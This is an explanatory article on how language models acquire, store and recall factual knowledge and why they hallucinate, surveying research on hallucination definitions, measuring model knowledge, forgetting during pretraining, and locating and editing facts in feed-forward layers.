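# Factual knowledge and plausible hallucination in language models

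## How language models produce answers, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from an enormous body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. In learning to predict text, the models pick up a wide range of facts, and they reply fluently to almost any factual question, but some of their replies are false. A false reply that reads like a true one is usually called a *hallucination*, although researchers disagree about what the word should cover.

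In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the strongest openly available models, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told the model to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates are wrong, because his birthday is in autumn.

### From a question to an answer

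*Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), traces how a language model answers an easier question, "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?"

The software first splits the question into tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model takes in and puts out. In English most tokens are close to whole words, but the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy comes to 27 tokens. In a chatbot, the software also places a system prompt before the question and adds markers to show where the user's turn begins. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which ran to 1,700 words for Claude Opus 4. The model receives all of this as a single text to continue.

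The model then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the token "Charles" gets a high probability. The software selects it, appends it to the text and runs the model again, and this time "Darwin" gets the highest probability. This process repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. No step looks the book up in a table or checks the name.

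"Charles" is probable because the training text contains a lot of writing about Darwin and many questions followed by answers, for instance in lists of frequently asked questions. A model that was never trained on this exact question was probably trained on other questions about authors, and it can generalise from those that a person's name comes next. This generalisation is very useful, but it can also lead to hallucination, because the model can apply it to any book, including one whose author it never learned.

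The software does not usually just take the most probable token, because text made that way is dull and repetitive. It draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities, after an adjustment called temperature. If uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A low temperature (τ) shifts probability toward the most likely words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, with four candidate words to follow "so long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 at τ = 1, 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and 0.95 at τ = 0.1. If one answer to a factual question has nearly all the probability, repeated attempts give the same answer. If the probability is spread over many dates, each attempt can produce a different one, which is the most likely explanation for the three birthdays given for Kalai.

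### What training puts into the parameters

Apart from the text of the prompt, everything a model uses to answer a question is in its parameters, the adjustable numbers that turn input into scores. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Jurafsky and Martin put the range across models in 2026 at under a billion to many trillions.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets the model's parameters. The model reads passages from a huge corpus (web pages, Wikipedia, books, academic papers) and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is zero at p = 1, about 0.7 at p = 0.5, and about 4.6 at p = 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

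Language models learn facts during training because facts help them predict text. The sentence "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" has one good ending, and a model whose parameters hold Virginia Woolf's name in some form will have a lower training loss there. Models learn in the same way that roses and dahlias are flowers, but they also learn biases, such as that the pronoun after "professor" is usually "he".

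The penalty measures only how far the model's predictions are from the text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that pretraining rewards predictable, coherent text but has no way to enforce correctness. The model is therefore trained to predict false sentences that are common on the web in the same way as true ones.

A model fresh from pretraining is called a base model. It continues text well but needs post-training to become a good assistant. In instruction tuning, the model trains on hundreds of thousands of questions and commands, each paired with a suitable response. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of candidate replies, one accepted and one rejected, usually by people, and becomes more likely to produce the accepted kind. Developers often use post-training to reduce false answers as well, and Kalai and colleagues try to explain why such answers persist afterward.

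Kalai and colleagues think that blaming hallucination entirely on word-by-word generation is a distraction. A model that has written "Kalai was born on" does have to continue somehow, but human speakers also produce one word at a time, and their statistical argument applies to any system fitted to the distribution of text in a corpus, however it generates text.

### With and without documents

A model can answer "Where is the Louvre?" without a document or search tool because its parameters encode the museum's location, which appeared many times in its pretraining text. Facts that a model can produce this way are its *parametric knowledge*. "Knowledge" is used loosely here to mean information that the right prompt will bring out, and does not imply belief or understanding.

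The alternative to having a model answer from its parameters alone is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant documents, the software adds them to the prompt, and the model composes its answer from them. Web search in a chatbot works roughly this way. Jurafsky and Martin list three problems with parametric answers that retrieval fixes: they are often wrong, they cannot draw on private documents such as a company's files or a person's email, and they include nothing from after the training date. The software can also show a retrieved passage next to the answer so that readers can check the answer against it.

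These abilities are distinct, and evaluators have begun to score them separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a suite of factual tests, has one part for questions answered from internal knowledge, another for questions answered with a search tool, and a third for answers that must stick to a supplied document.

Parametric answering, in which a model answers without documents, is the main subject here because the answer can only come from the model's parameters. When a model with a search tool gets a fact wrong, the search may have missed the right page, the page may have been wrong, or the model may have misreported it. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) chose questions without documents for their experiments in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* for this reason. Search does not eliminate the problem, since it may return nothing that helps the model answer. Kalai and colleagues state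 that their analysis also covers models with search.

### Facts with a rule and facts without one

Here, a fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). A question contains two of these parts, and its answer is the third. "What is the capital of France?" contains the relation and the object. The same fact also answers "Which country is Paris the capital of?", which contains the subject and the relation.

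Some facts follow from a rule, and a model that has learned the rule can correctly answer cases it has never seen. Spelling mostly works this way, and models rarely misspell. But models can still make mistakes when a rule exists. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and two other systems gave answers as high as 6 and 7. The models of May 2025 had learned the rule for counting letters poorly, perhaps in part because they process text as tokens rather than letters.

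A person's birthday can't be worked out from their name, their career or other people's birthdays. Unless the training text contained the date and the model's parameters retained it, the model can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues call facts of this sort arbitrary. Other facts are only partly arbitrary. For example, naming a country's biggest city often gives the right capital, though not for Australia. But much of what people look up, such as dates, authors, places of birth and dissertation titles, is close to fully arbitrary and can be learned only by memorising.

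### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" comes from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. Researchers first applied it to systems that summarise, translate or describe data. These systems always work from a source, so Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, gave the standard definition as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content".

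Faithfulness to a source is different from truth about the world. Under a definition based on faithfulness, a correct date that a summary adds to an article is a hallucination, but a mistake it repeats from the article is not. The title of the 2022 paper *Hallucinated but Factual!* refers to the first case. The definition doesn't apply when someone asks a model for a person's birthday without supplying a source.

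Later writers therefore define hallucination by comparing a model's output with the facts. For Jurafsky and Martin, a hallucination is "a response that is not faithful to the facts of the world", and for Kalai and colleagues it is a plausible falsehood. Kalai and colleagues also mention a rival definition, output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Under that definition, a popular myth repeated from the training data is false but not a hallucination. The terms for types of hallucination have also changed meaning. In early surveys, as Kim and colleagues describe them, an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source and an "extrinsic" one adds something unverifiable. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the user's prompt and "extrinsic" for output that contradicts the training data or external reality. Some researchers would replace the word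 "hallucination" with "fabrication" or "confabulation".

Definitions also differ on whether an error expressed with doubt is a hallucination, and this difference matters more for what follows. Suppose a model replies, "I'm not sure, but perhaps 3 July," and the date is wrong. That is a hallucination if the term covers any factual error. Kim and colleagues say it is not, because they reserve the term for confident errors, and they count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. They argue that current models are fluent by default, so sounding plausible no longer distinguishes one response from another, and that an error stated without doubt is the dangerous kind because the reader gets no cue to check it.

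In the same 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues examined how hallucination was defined in the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 32 (35%) defined it as a confident or plausible error. Another 36 (40%) counted any factual error regardless of confidence, 19 (21%) meant unfaithfulness to a source, and 4 meant inconsistency within a response. More than half (55) treated all incorrect outputs alike. The team also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers before showing them its own hypotheses. Of the 24, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, and 4 said their own work had done so.

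Twenty-four authors is a small group, and the people who sorted the papers were promoting their own definition. Still, the papers spread so widely over the categories that a few disputed classifications would change little. Two published hallucination figures may therefore measure different things, and a model that often says it doesn't know can look bad on one and good on the other.

From here on, a hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact without signalling doubt. A myth repeated as fact from the training text counts, but an abstention such as "I don't know" or a clearly hedged wrong guess does not. A lucky guess does not count either, even if the model arrived at it in exactly the way it arrives at wrong ones, because the definition depends on the output and not on the process that produced it.

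The number of hallucinations counted also depends on how the question is asked. Kim and colleagues put factual questions to two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, in many variants, partly to see whether rewording would bring out a right answer. When the instructions demanded an answer and nothing else, 2% of the questions the models had got wrong were classed as expressed uncertainty. Adding an instruction that allowed the reply "I don't know" raised that to 32%. The category is broad, because a question falls into it if at least one variant produces an admission of ignorance and none produces the correct answer. But the models' parameters were the same in both conditions, so many of the plain wrong answers came from models that could produce an admission of ignorance when the prompt allowed it.

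The prompt asking for Kalai's birthday also gave the model the option not to answer, but it still produced three dates. Why does a model with so much factual knowledge answer questions that go beyond it?

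## How much language models know

Researchers look for the limits of a model's knowledge by asking it questions, and they began doing so systematically in 2019. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni and colleagues (2019) had pretrained models fill in missing facts in sentences and showed that the models can serve as stores of facts. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) found in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* that larger models hold more knowledge. Both teams chose their facts in advance, as most testers still do, but a fixed list of questions can't reveal knowledge that nobody thought to ask about. In *GPTKB Studio*, Giordano, Hu and Razniewski (2026) call this problem availability bias, a term from the psychology of judgement.

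### A model's knowledge written out

GPTKB, a project based in Dresden, takes each new question from the model's earlier answers instead of from a fixed list. Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) describe its second version, GPTKB 2.0, in *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale*. They took all its facts from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, without documents or search, and used the smaller GPT-5-mini for sorting.

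The run started from a single entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The software asked GPT-5.1 for facts about him as triples of subject, relation and object. GPT-5-mini then sorted the objects into named things and plain values, such as dates. It received the whole triple each time because the same string can be either. For example, 01099 is a postcode in a triple about a district of Dresden, but a band in a triple about one of the band's members.

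The software then checked whether each named thing was already in the knowledge base by giving GPT-5-mini the five entries with the most similar names, along with the triple the name came from. For example, if the triple lists "Munich" among the notable works of the actor Mathieu Amalric, the name refers to Steven Spielberg's 2005 film, so the existing entry for the city doesn't match. When nothing matched, GPT-5.1 wrote a short description of the new entity, and the software made a second comparison with any entries that had exactly the same name. If there was still no match, the entity went into the queue for its own request. The finished knowledge base has separate entries for 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law".

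Hu and colleagues consider the choice of Bush as the starting point unimportant. New York, the United States and the Second World War are all one step away from him, and most other well-connected ones lead to the same places.

GPTKB 2.0 held 38.4 million triples and 1.6 million entities after 70 days and 47.7 million requests, at a cost of $6,992. Human checkers compared 200 random triples with web sources and judged 94.5% true and 2% false, with the rest undecided. The margin of error is about three percentage points, but an automated judge that checked 1,000 triples rated a similar share true, 92.8%. In the companion paper *GPTKB 2.0*, Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski (2026) also ran the automated judge without the description of each triple's subject. The share judged true fell to 80%, so many triples are hard to interpret on their own.

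Many of the entities are obscure. Hu and colleagues looked for 1,000 of them in Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers maintain, and 36.8% had no entry. At that rate, nearly 590,000 entities in the whole knowledge base would be missing from Wikidata. The team then searched the web for the missing entities and confirmed that 90.5% exist. It found no supporting evidence for 4.6%, some of which the model may have invented. So GPT-5.1 can name several hundred thousand real things that are not in Wikidata.

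These totals are a lower bound on what GPT-5.1 holds. Giordano and colleagues say the same of all such projects, because rewording the request can bring out different facts. In a trial, GPT-5.1 returned a median of 47 triples per entity, but it must hold more than that about the United States. The run also seems to have stopped before reaching every entity. Hu and colleagues report an average of 38.4 triples per entity, which fits the total only if the software asked about roughly a million entities. It would then have left out about 600,000 others that GPT-5.1 had named. A few per cent of the triples are false and some repeat others in different words, so the number of distinct true facts written out is somewhat below 38.4 million.

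The count also depends heavily on the method. The previous version, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), drew 100 million triples from GPT-4.1, more than twice as many as the later version drew from GPT-5.1. Only 75.5% of a sample of 1,000 were true, and 19.5% were false. *GPTKB v1.5* also told entities apart by name alone, so it could count one thing several times under different names. The later version being smaller therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 knows less than GPT-4.1.

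### An encyclopedia from memory

Most people encounter a model's knowledge in prose, where the model has to write whole paragraphs about a subject. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia without any sources, again starting from Vannevar Bush. The model wrote an article about him in Wikipedia's format, with links to other subjects. Software removed duplicates and generic words such as "engineer", and the remaining links became the subjects of further articles. GPT-5-mini wrote 1,008,947 articles this way. A DeepSeek model and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each.

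To check an article, a second model broke it into up to ten claims. The software fetched evidence using only the subject's name, so the article's contents could not influence the search. The second model then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not settled by the evidence. A human annotator reviewed 99 of the verdicts based on Wikipedia and mostly agreed with them.

Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's articles at random, and 567 of them had a counterpart on Wikipedia. In those 567, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and neither supported nor refuted 30.5%. The supported share fell with distance from Bush, the starting point. It was 94.0% for subjects one link away, based on only ten articles, and in the larger samples further out it fell from 84.6% at two links to 56.0% at six. The refuted share never exceeded 2%, while the share neither supported nor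 refuted rose to 43%.

GPT-5-mini scores about 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but Saeed and Razniewski argue that such scores give too favourable a picture. MMLU scores aren't directly comparable with LLMpedia's results, because every MMLU question has a known answer, while many claims in LLMpedia have no Wikipedia entry to confirm them. Within LLMpedia, a subject's fame makes a large difference. When GPT-5-mini wrote about the subjects of Wikipedia's 1,000 most-edited articles, Wikipedia supported 86.0% of its claims. A benchmark of well-known facts therefore reveals little about how accurate the same model is on subjects six links from the starting topic.

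It is unclear how many of the unsettled claims are true. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the decline mainly to thin coverage in Wikipedia, because the share of refuted claims hardly changes. This is weak evidence, because a source can refute a false claim only if it covers the point. Wikipedia rarely covers the minor details of an obscure subject, so an invented detail would usually count as unsettled too. In *LLMPEDIA*, a later paper on the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) concede that the evidence cannot separate long-tail knowledge from plausible hallucination, and warn that some of the subjects may not exist.

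Some of the unsettled claims are certainly true. In the article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four claims and did not settle six. A wider set of websites confirmed five of those six, though this is only one article, about a well-documented conference. For subjects with no Wikipedia page, the wider set supported 57.6% of the claims for which it had usable information. The true accuracy of GPT-5-mini's articles on Wikipedia subjects could be almost anywhere between 68% and 99%.

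This also explains most of the apparent conflict with GPTKB 2.0, where 94.5% of triples were true. GPTKB's checkers searched the web for each triple, while LLMpedia's main figure relies on one Wikipedia article per subject. The larger GPT-5.1 may also have more factual knowledge than GPT-5-mini.

### Model size and the long tail

Since about 2023, the researcher Bojie Li and colleagues have asked each new model about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university whose puzzles have unusual titles. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could describe the contest, but when asked for its puzzles it gave the same five invented titles for nine different years. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed about 19 real titles from 2023. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, gave the correct founding year but made up the titles, so a model can evidently know one fact about a subject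 without knowing another.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) based a 1,400-question test on this habit, and 201 models answered it. The questions ask for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts. Li calls them incompressible because a model has to store each one, and each parameter can hold only a few bits.

Li used six models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of obscurity. A question belongs to the third tier, for instance, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The tasks include naming the capital of France in the first tier, the person who first produced liquid helium (Heike Kamerlingh Onnes) in the third, and, in the sixth, the research field of the computer scientist Janick Edinger and one paper, system, institution or co-author linked to that work. Each model's score is the average of its accuracies in the seven tiers,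 with no penalty for wrong answers.

To relate these scores to size, Li used 93 open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. They range from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. With N as the number of parameters, the scores fall close to a line of the form

accuracy = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + constant

Every tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points, and a doubling adds about 5. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number predicts the score better than the number in use.

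In the first tier, accuracy rises only 7 points per tenfold increase in model size, since even small models get most of those questions right. It rises fastest in the fourth tier, by 30 points, and by just 2 in the seventh, because nearly all the models are still too small. The best models answer 22–28% of the seventh tier correctly, and some of those answers are lucky guesses. Li's explanation is that facts differ enormously in how often they appear in text, and larger models retain rarer facts. Accuracy in each tier therefore begins to rise at a different model size, and the seven curves add up to something close to a straight line.

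Part of this pattern comes from how Li built the test. Li dropped questions that a smaller model on the ladder answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, which favours larger models. But the line still fits when Li predicts each model's size from the other models. Scores on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions Li did not design, have a similarly close relation to model size, though only across ten models.

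Newer models do not seem to know more than older models of the same size. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with an uncertainty range from a slight fall to a gain of 0.33 points a month (about 4 points a year). On GPQA Diamond, a test that depends much more on reasoning, the gain at a fixed size was about 2 points a month. Developers have learned to fit more reasoning ability into a small model, but apparently not many more facts. Hackergame is consistent with this, because a model can gain some facts and lack others without the total changing much.

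Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts, and Li also used the line in reverse to estimate them. The estimates are very rough, with a 90% range that extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, estimated at 4.7 trillion parameters, that range is 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Estimates for the largest closed models are even less certain, because only a couple of the models behind the line have a trillion parameters or more. Refusals also lower the estimates, since a model that replies "I don't know" scores zero even if its parameters hold the fact. The method puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters and the earlier Opus 4.6 at about 1.3 trillion. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower bounds.

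Li revised the work after two outside checkers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the scoring in the first version did not match its description and that the size estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li removed the penalty and then set aside 89 faulty or ambiguous questions. The relation between knowledge and size still held after these changes, and it is much better supported than any single estimate of a model's size.

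The probes also suggest that a fact's obscurity depends only partly on how famous its subject is. For places, institutions and similar entities with pages in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models gave the name correctly 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. For entities with five editions or fewer, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge without mentioning when it opened. Models also give the founding years of academic journals correctly more often than the journals' fame would predict, and those of towns much less often. Li suggests that a fact's obscurity depends on how many documents state it. That would explain these differences, but Li had no access to the training text and could not count the documents directly.

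### Which people and projects models recognise

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested whether language models know anything at all about 4,685 people, projects, organisations and events. Each of 36 models was given the name with a short description, such as a person's job and field, and asked to say what it knew or reply "unknown". Another model compared each reply with a reference text. A reply passed only if it contained a specific, correct fact that the model could not have guessed or taken from the description. The score for each name, called NameRank, is the share of the 36 models that passed. Made-up people and projects scored 0.02 or less, so models rarely passed by inventing plausible details.

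| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| Inventors of named methods | 0.65 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Authors of award-winning papers | 0.53 |
| Ordinary researchers with a citation record | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
| Listed authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
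| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

Nobel, Turing and Fields laureates had recognition scores above 0.95. Below that level, a difficult achievement adds little to a person's score unless it comes with something that others write about by name. In seven of ten pairs of a creator and a creation, models recognised the creation more often. For example, the software library Tianshou scored 0.78 and its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. The exceptions were people such as Demis Hassabis and Andrej Karpathy, who are well known for other reasons.

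Heavy use of a website does not guarantee a high score either. The website tuixue.online, which tracked openings for US visa appointments, had almost a million users at its peak but scored only 0.39. A course-review site for Chinese students, icourse.club, scored 0.14. Li and Shi think people passed on what these sites do without writing down their names.

Recognition also depends on where a person works. Computer science faculty in the United States scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.33 in China and 0.26 in India. Even among people with similar citation counts, those at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than those at two other campuses, both in California. Li and Shi attribute this to the larger amount of English-language material around American researchers, such as newsletters, podcasts and tutorials. Again, they did not measure the training text, and other differences between the groups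 could contribute. The ranking of the groups stayed the same when models from two other developers judged the replies, though the scores changed.

News events offer a better check, because Wikipedia records how many people read about each one and when. For 258 events from 2021 to 2023, peak readership explained 34% of the variation in recognition. How long the interest lasted explained less than 5 additional percentage points. A few days of heavy news coverage produce far more documents than readers who look the story up months later.

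### What the tests miss

Each of these tests needs a written source to confirm an answer, so poorly documented facts tend to drop out of the results. Another limitation is the range of languages tested. Li and Shi repeated the test for 240 of their entities in Chinese, and no group's score changed by more than 0.04. This suggests that a model which recognises a name in English usually recognises it in Chinese. It doesn't show how well models know things that people have written about only in Chinese, or only in a language with far less text online. The main GPTKB runs each used a single language, and the choice can affect how many facts a model produces. When Giordano and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 4 26B for everything it knew about San Francisco, it produced 63,900 facts in Spanish and 51,200 in English. They don't report how many of either set were true.

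Local knowledge is even thinner. The same team drew an average of 5,191 triples from Llama 3.3 70B when starting from the ancient city of Babylon, but only 41 when starting from the German town of Radebeul. A resident could probably list more than 41 facts about the town, but many of them would be hard to confirm. In LLMpedia, 28% of the subjects without a Wikipedia page had no usable web evidence either, and the accuracy figures exclude those subjects.

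Recent events are a different problem, because a model's parameters stop changing when training ends, while people go on writing about an event for years. In Li's probes, models knew entities founded between 1900 and 1950 best, with an average score of 0.40, compared with 0.26 for those founded since 2000. The news events in NameRank all date from 2023 or earlier, so people had years to write about most of them before the newest models were trained. Models would probably do much worse on an event that happened a month before their training ended.

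Some facts were never written down, such as what a particular family ate last Tuesday or who first suggested the name of a village shop. They are in neither the training text nor any answer key. A model can still answer questions about them, but the accuracy scores here would not include its errors.

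## How facts are learned and stored in a model

A model stores a fact in its parameters gradually. Each time the fact appears in the training text, pretraining slightly raises the probability of the right words, and part of that gain is lost as the model trains on other text. Whether the model ends up knowing the fact depends mostly on how often it appears, but also on how it is worded and how large the model is.

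### Learning and forgetting

To measure these gains, researchers need facts that cannot have appeared in a model's earlier training data. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues used GPT-4 to write passages about fictional but realistic subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They then resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a family of open models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions, and inserted the passages into the ordinary training text. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical words, and some ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances.

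The team tested the model on 1,800 incomplete sentences and recorded the probability it gave to the right ending after every training step. Some sentences came word for word from a passage, some were paraphrases, and some required the model to combine several statements. In every group, the average probability jumped soon after the model trained on the passage and then fell. The jump was largest for the copied sentences and smallest for those that combined statements. What remained of these gains accumulated with repeated training on the passage.

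Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed. If R(t) is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, the measurements roughly fit

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a × log(t₂/t₁)

so the model loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. A larger value of a means faster forgetting. In a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, a was 0.25 for the paraphrased test sentences after identical repeats and 0.23 after varied ones. Chang and colleagues conclude that varied wording slows forgetting. The evidence for this is weak, because in a version that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens both figures were 0.21.

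Wording probably matters more for how a model stores a fact. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that models reproduce more of their training text verbatim when that text is duplicated more often. But in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), citing earlier work, report that models trained on a single wording of each person's biography could memorise the words and still answer almost no questions about the person.

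Forgetting may also explain why models miss rare facts. If a model sees a fact again before it has lost what it gained from the last mention, the gains accumulate until the right answer becomes the most probable one. If the gap between mentions is too long, the model loses almost all of the gain each time, and further training on the same mix of text doesn't help. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending their fitted lines to the point where none of the gain remains, so its application to facts in real text is a hypothesis. They expect the threshold to differ between types of fact.

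The gains per exposure were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter one. They were no larger late in pretraining than early on, so a model doesn't get better at absorbing facts as it trains. Longer training on more varied text probably helps because more facts come up often enough to be learned. The effect of model size may partly explain why measured knowledge grows steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, since a larger model learns more from each mention of a rare fact.

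### When confident errors first appear

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked a small model from the start of training. It had 44 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary table, and trained only on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a major, an employer and a current city. Software inserted these values into templates to produce sentences such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". The team tested the model on each person using templates it had never seen for that person, so it could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

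The model first learned which values are common. It then did as well as a system can without knowing anything about individuals. If 300 universities are equally common, for example, such a system gives each a probability of 1/300. Performance then stopped improving for a long period, nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. The model began to connect particular people with their values only after this period.

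During the standstill, the model's attention layers, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, came to focus more on the person's name. To check that the lack of this focus had been holding up learning, the team restarted training from scratch with the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the standstill, and the standstill disappeared. The standstill was also shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest, though the model then learned facts about the rarer people more slowly.

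Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who were not in the training data. Once the model began to learn facts about people in the data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about unseen people. It was less confident about unseen people than about those in the data, but more confident than the overall frequency of each value justified. This suggests that the model had learned to produce one specific value for any name. The biographies always gave a value and never said that a fact was unknown, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would behave after training on text that does both.

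Training a model on new facts can also damage its recall of old ones. When Zucchet and colleagues then trained their model only on new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a tiny network with no attention layers behaved in much the same way. They conclude that the damage was mainly in the feed-forward layers, the other main component of these models.

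### Feed-forward layers as a memory

Inside a model, each token is a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers revise. Attention layers bring information from other tokens into the vector. Feed-forward layers then process each vector separately. If x is the vector that enters a feed-forward layer, the output, apart from small constants, is

output = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = φ(x · kᵢ)

Here kᵢ and vᵢ are vectors of parameters learned in training. The layer multiplies x by each kᵢ to measure how closely they match. The function φ turns the match into a weight mᵢ, and the layer adds up all the vᵢ, each multiplied by its weight. A typical layer has four times as many of these pairs as there are numbers in x, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A model with vectors of 4,096 numbers would therefore have 16,384 pairs in every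 feed-forward layer.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues pointed out that this formula nearly matches that of an older design for artificial memory, in which a "key" selects what to retrieve and a "value" holds the content. They conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours the words that tend to follow the pattern. For a prompt about the Louvre, keys that match the museum's name would get large weights, and their values would push the output towards "Paris". Jia, Li and colleagues report in the survey *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) that the 2020 experiments linked keys to patterns that people can recognise.

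A key-value pair doesn't have to correspond to one fact. The output is a sum over thousands of pairs, so many of them can contribute to a single answer. One key can also respond to several unrelated subjects.

### Editing a fact

If facts are in the feed-forward layers, researchers should be able to change a fact by changing the right parameters. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses a method called causal tracing to look for those parameters. Suppose the prompt is "The Louvre is in the city of". The researchers run the model normally and record its internal vectors and the probability of "Paris". They run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "Louvre", which makes "Paris" much less probable. They then repeat the noisy run but restore one recorded vector, at a single layer and token. If "Paris" becomes probable again, that vector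 carried information the answer depends on.

The tracing pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name. To edit a fact, Meng and colleagues therefore changed one matrix of parameters, W, in one of these layers:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

The added term is the product of two vectors. One determines which inputs trigger the change, and the other determines what the change adds to the output. Their method, ROME, could make a model complete sentences about a subject with a new, false object. They tested it on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and 2,000 in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. Edits at the locations identified by the tracing carried over best to other prompts about the subject and changed other facts least. Ordinary further training was much less precise. It taught GPT-J every new fact, but the model then answered nearly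 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrongly.

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that a later method, MEMIT, can edit up to 10,000 facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the tracing procedure on a two-layer model with artificial facts. The earlier result held, with the first feed-forward layer affecting the answers more than the second.

### Does a fact have one location?

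Successfully editing a fact by changing one layer doesn't prove that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of causal tracing with the success of edits, using several editing methods and several versions of the task, including erasing a fact and strengthening one that the model already knew. Tracing predicted only very weakly where an edit would succeed. A change in one layer can apparently override information that comes from somewhere else.

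Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without feed-forward layers could still store about as much per parameter as models with them, provided they were trained on each fact 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, removing the layers reduced capacity by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can therefore store facts too, at least when a model has no feed-forward layers and is trained on each fact often enough.

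Jia and colleagues describe the feed-forward and attention accounts as two competing hypotheses, and also discuss work by Yao and colleagues that combines the two. Yao and colleagues cut connections between individual components and identified "knowledge circuits", groups of attention and feed-forward components that together produce a fact.

The view that ordinary models store much of their factual knowledge in feed-forward layers is well supported by the evidence from tracing, edits and the damage from new facts. The idea that each fact has its own separate location has much less support. Most of the evidence comes from models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and the largest current models are hundreds of times bigger.

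### Counting facts in bits

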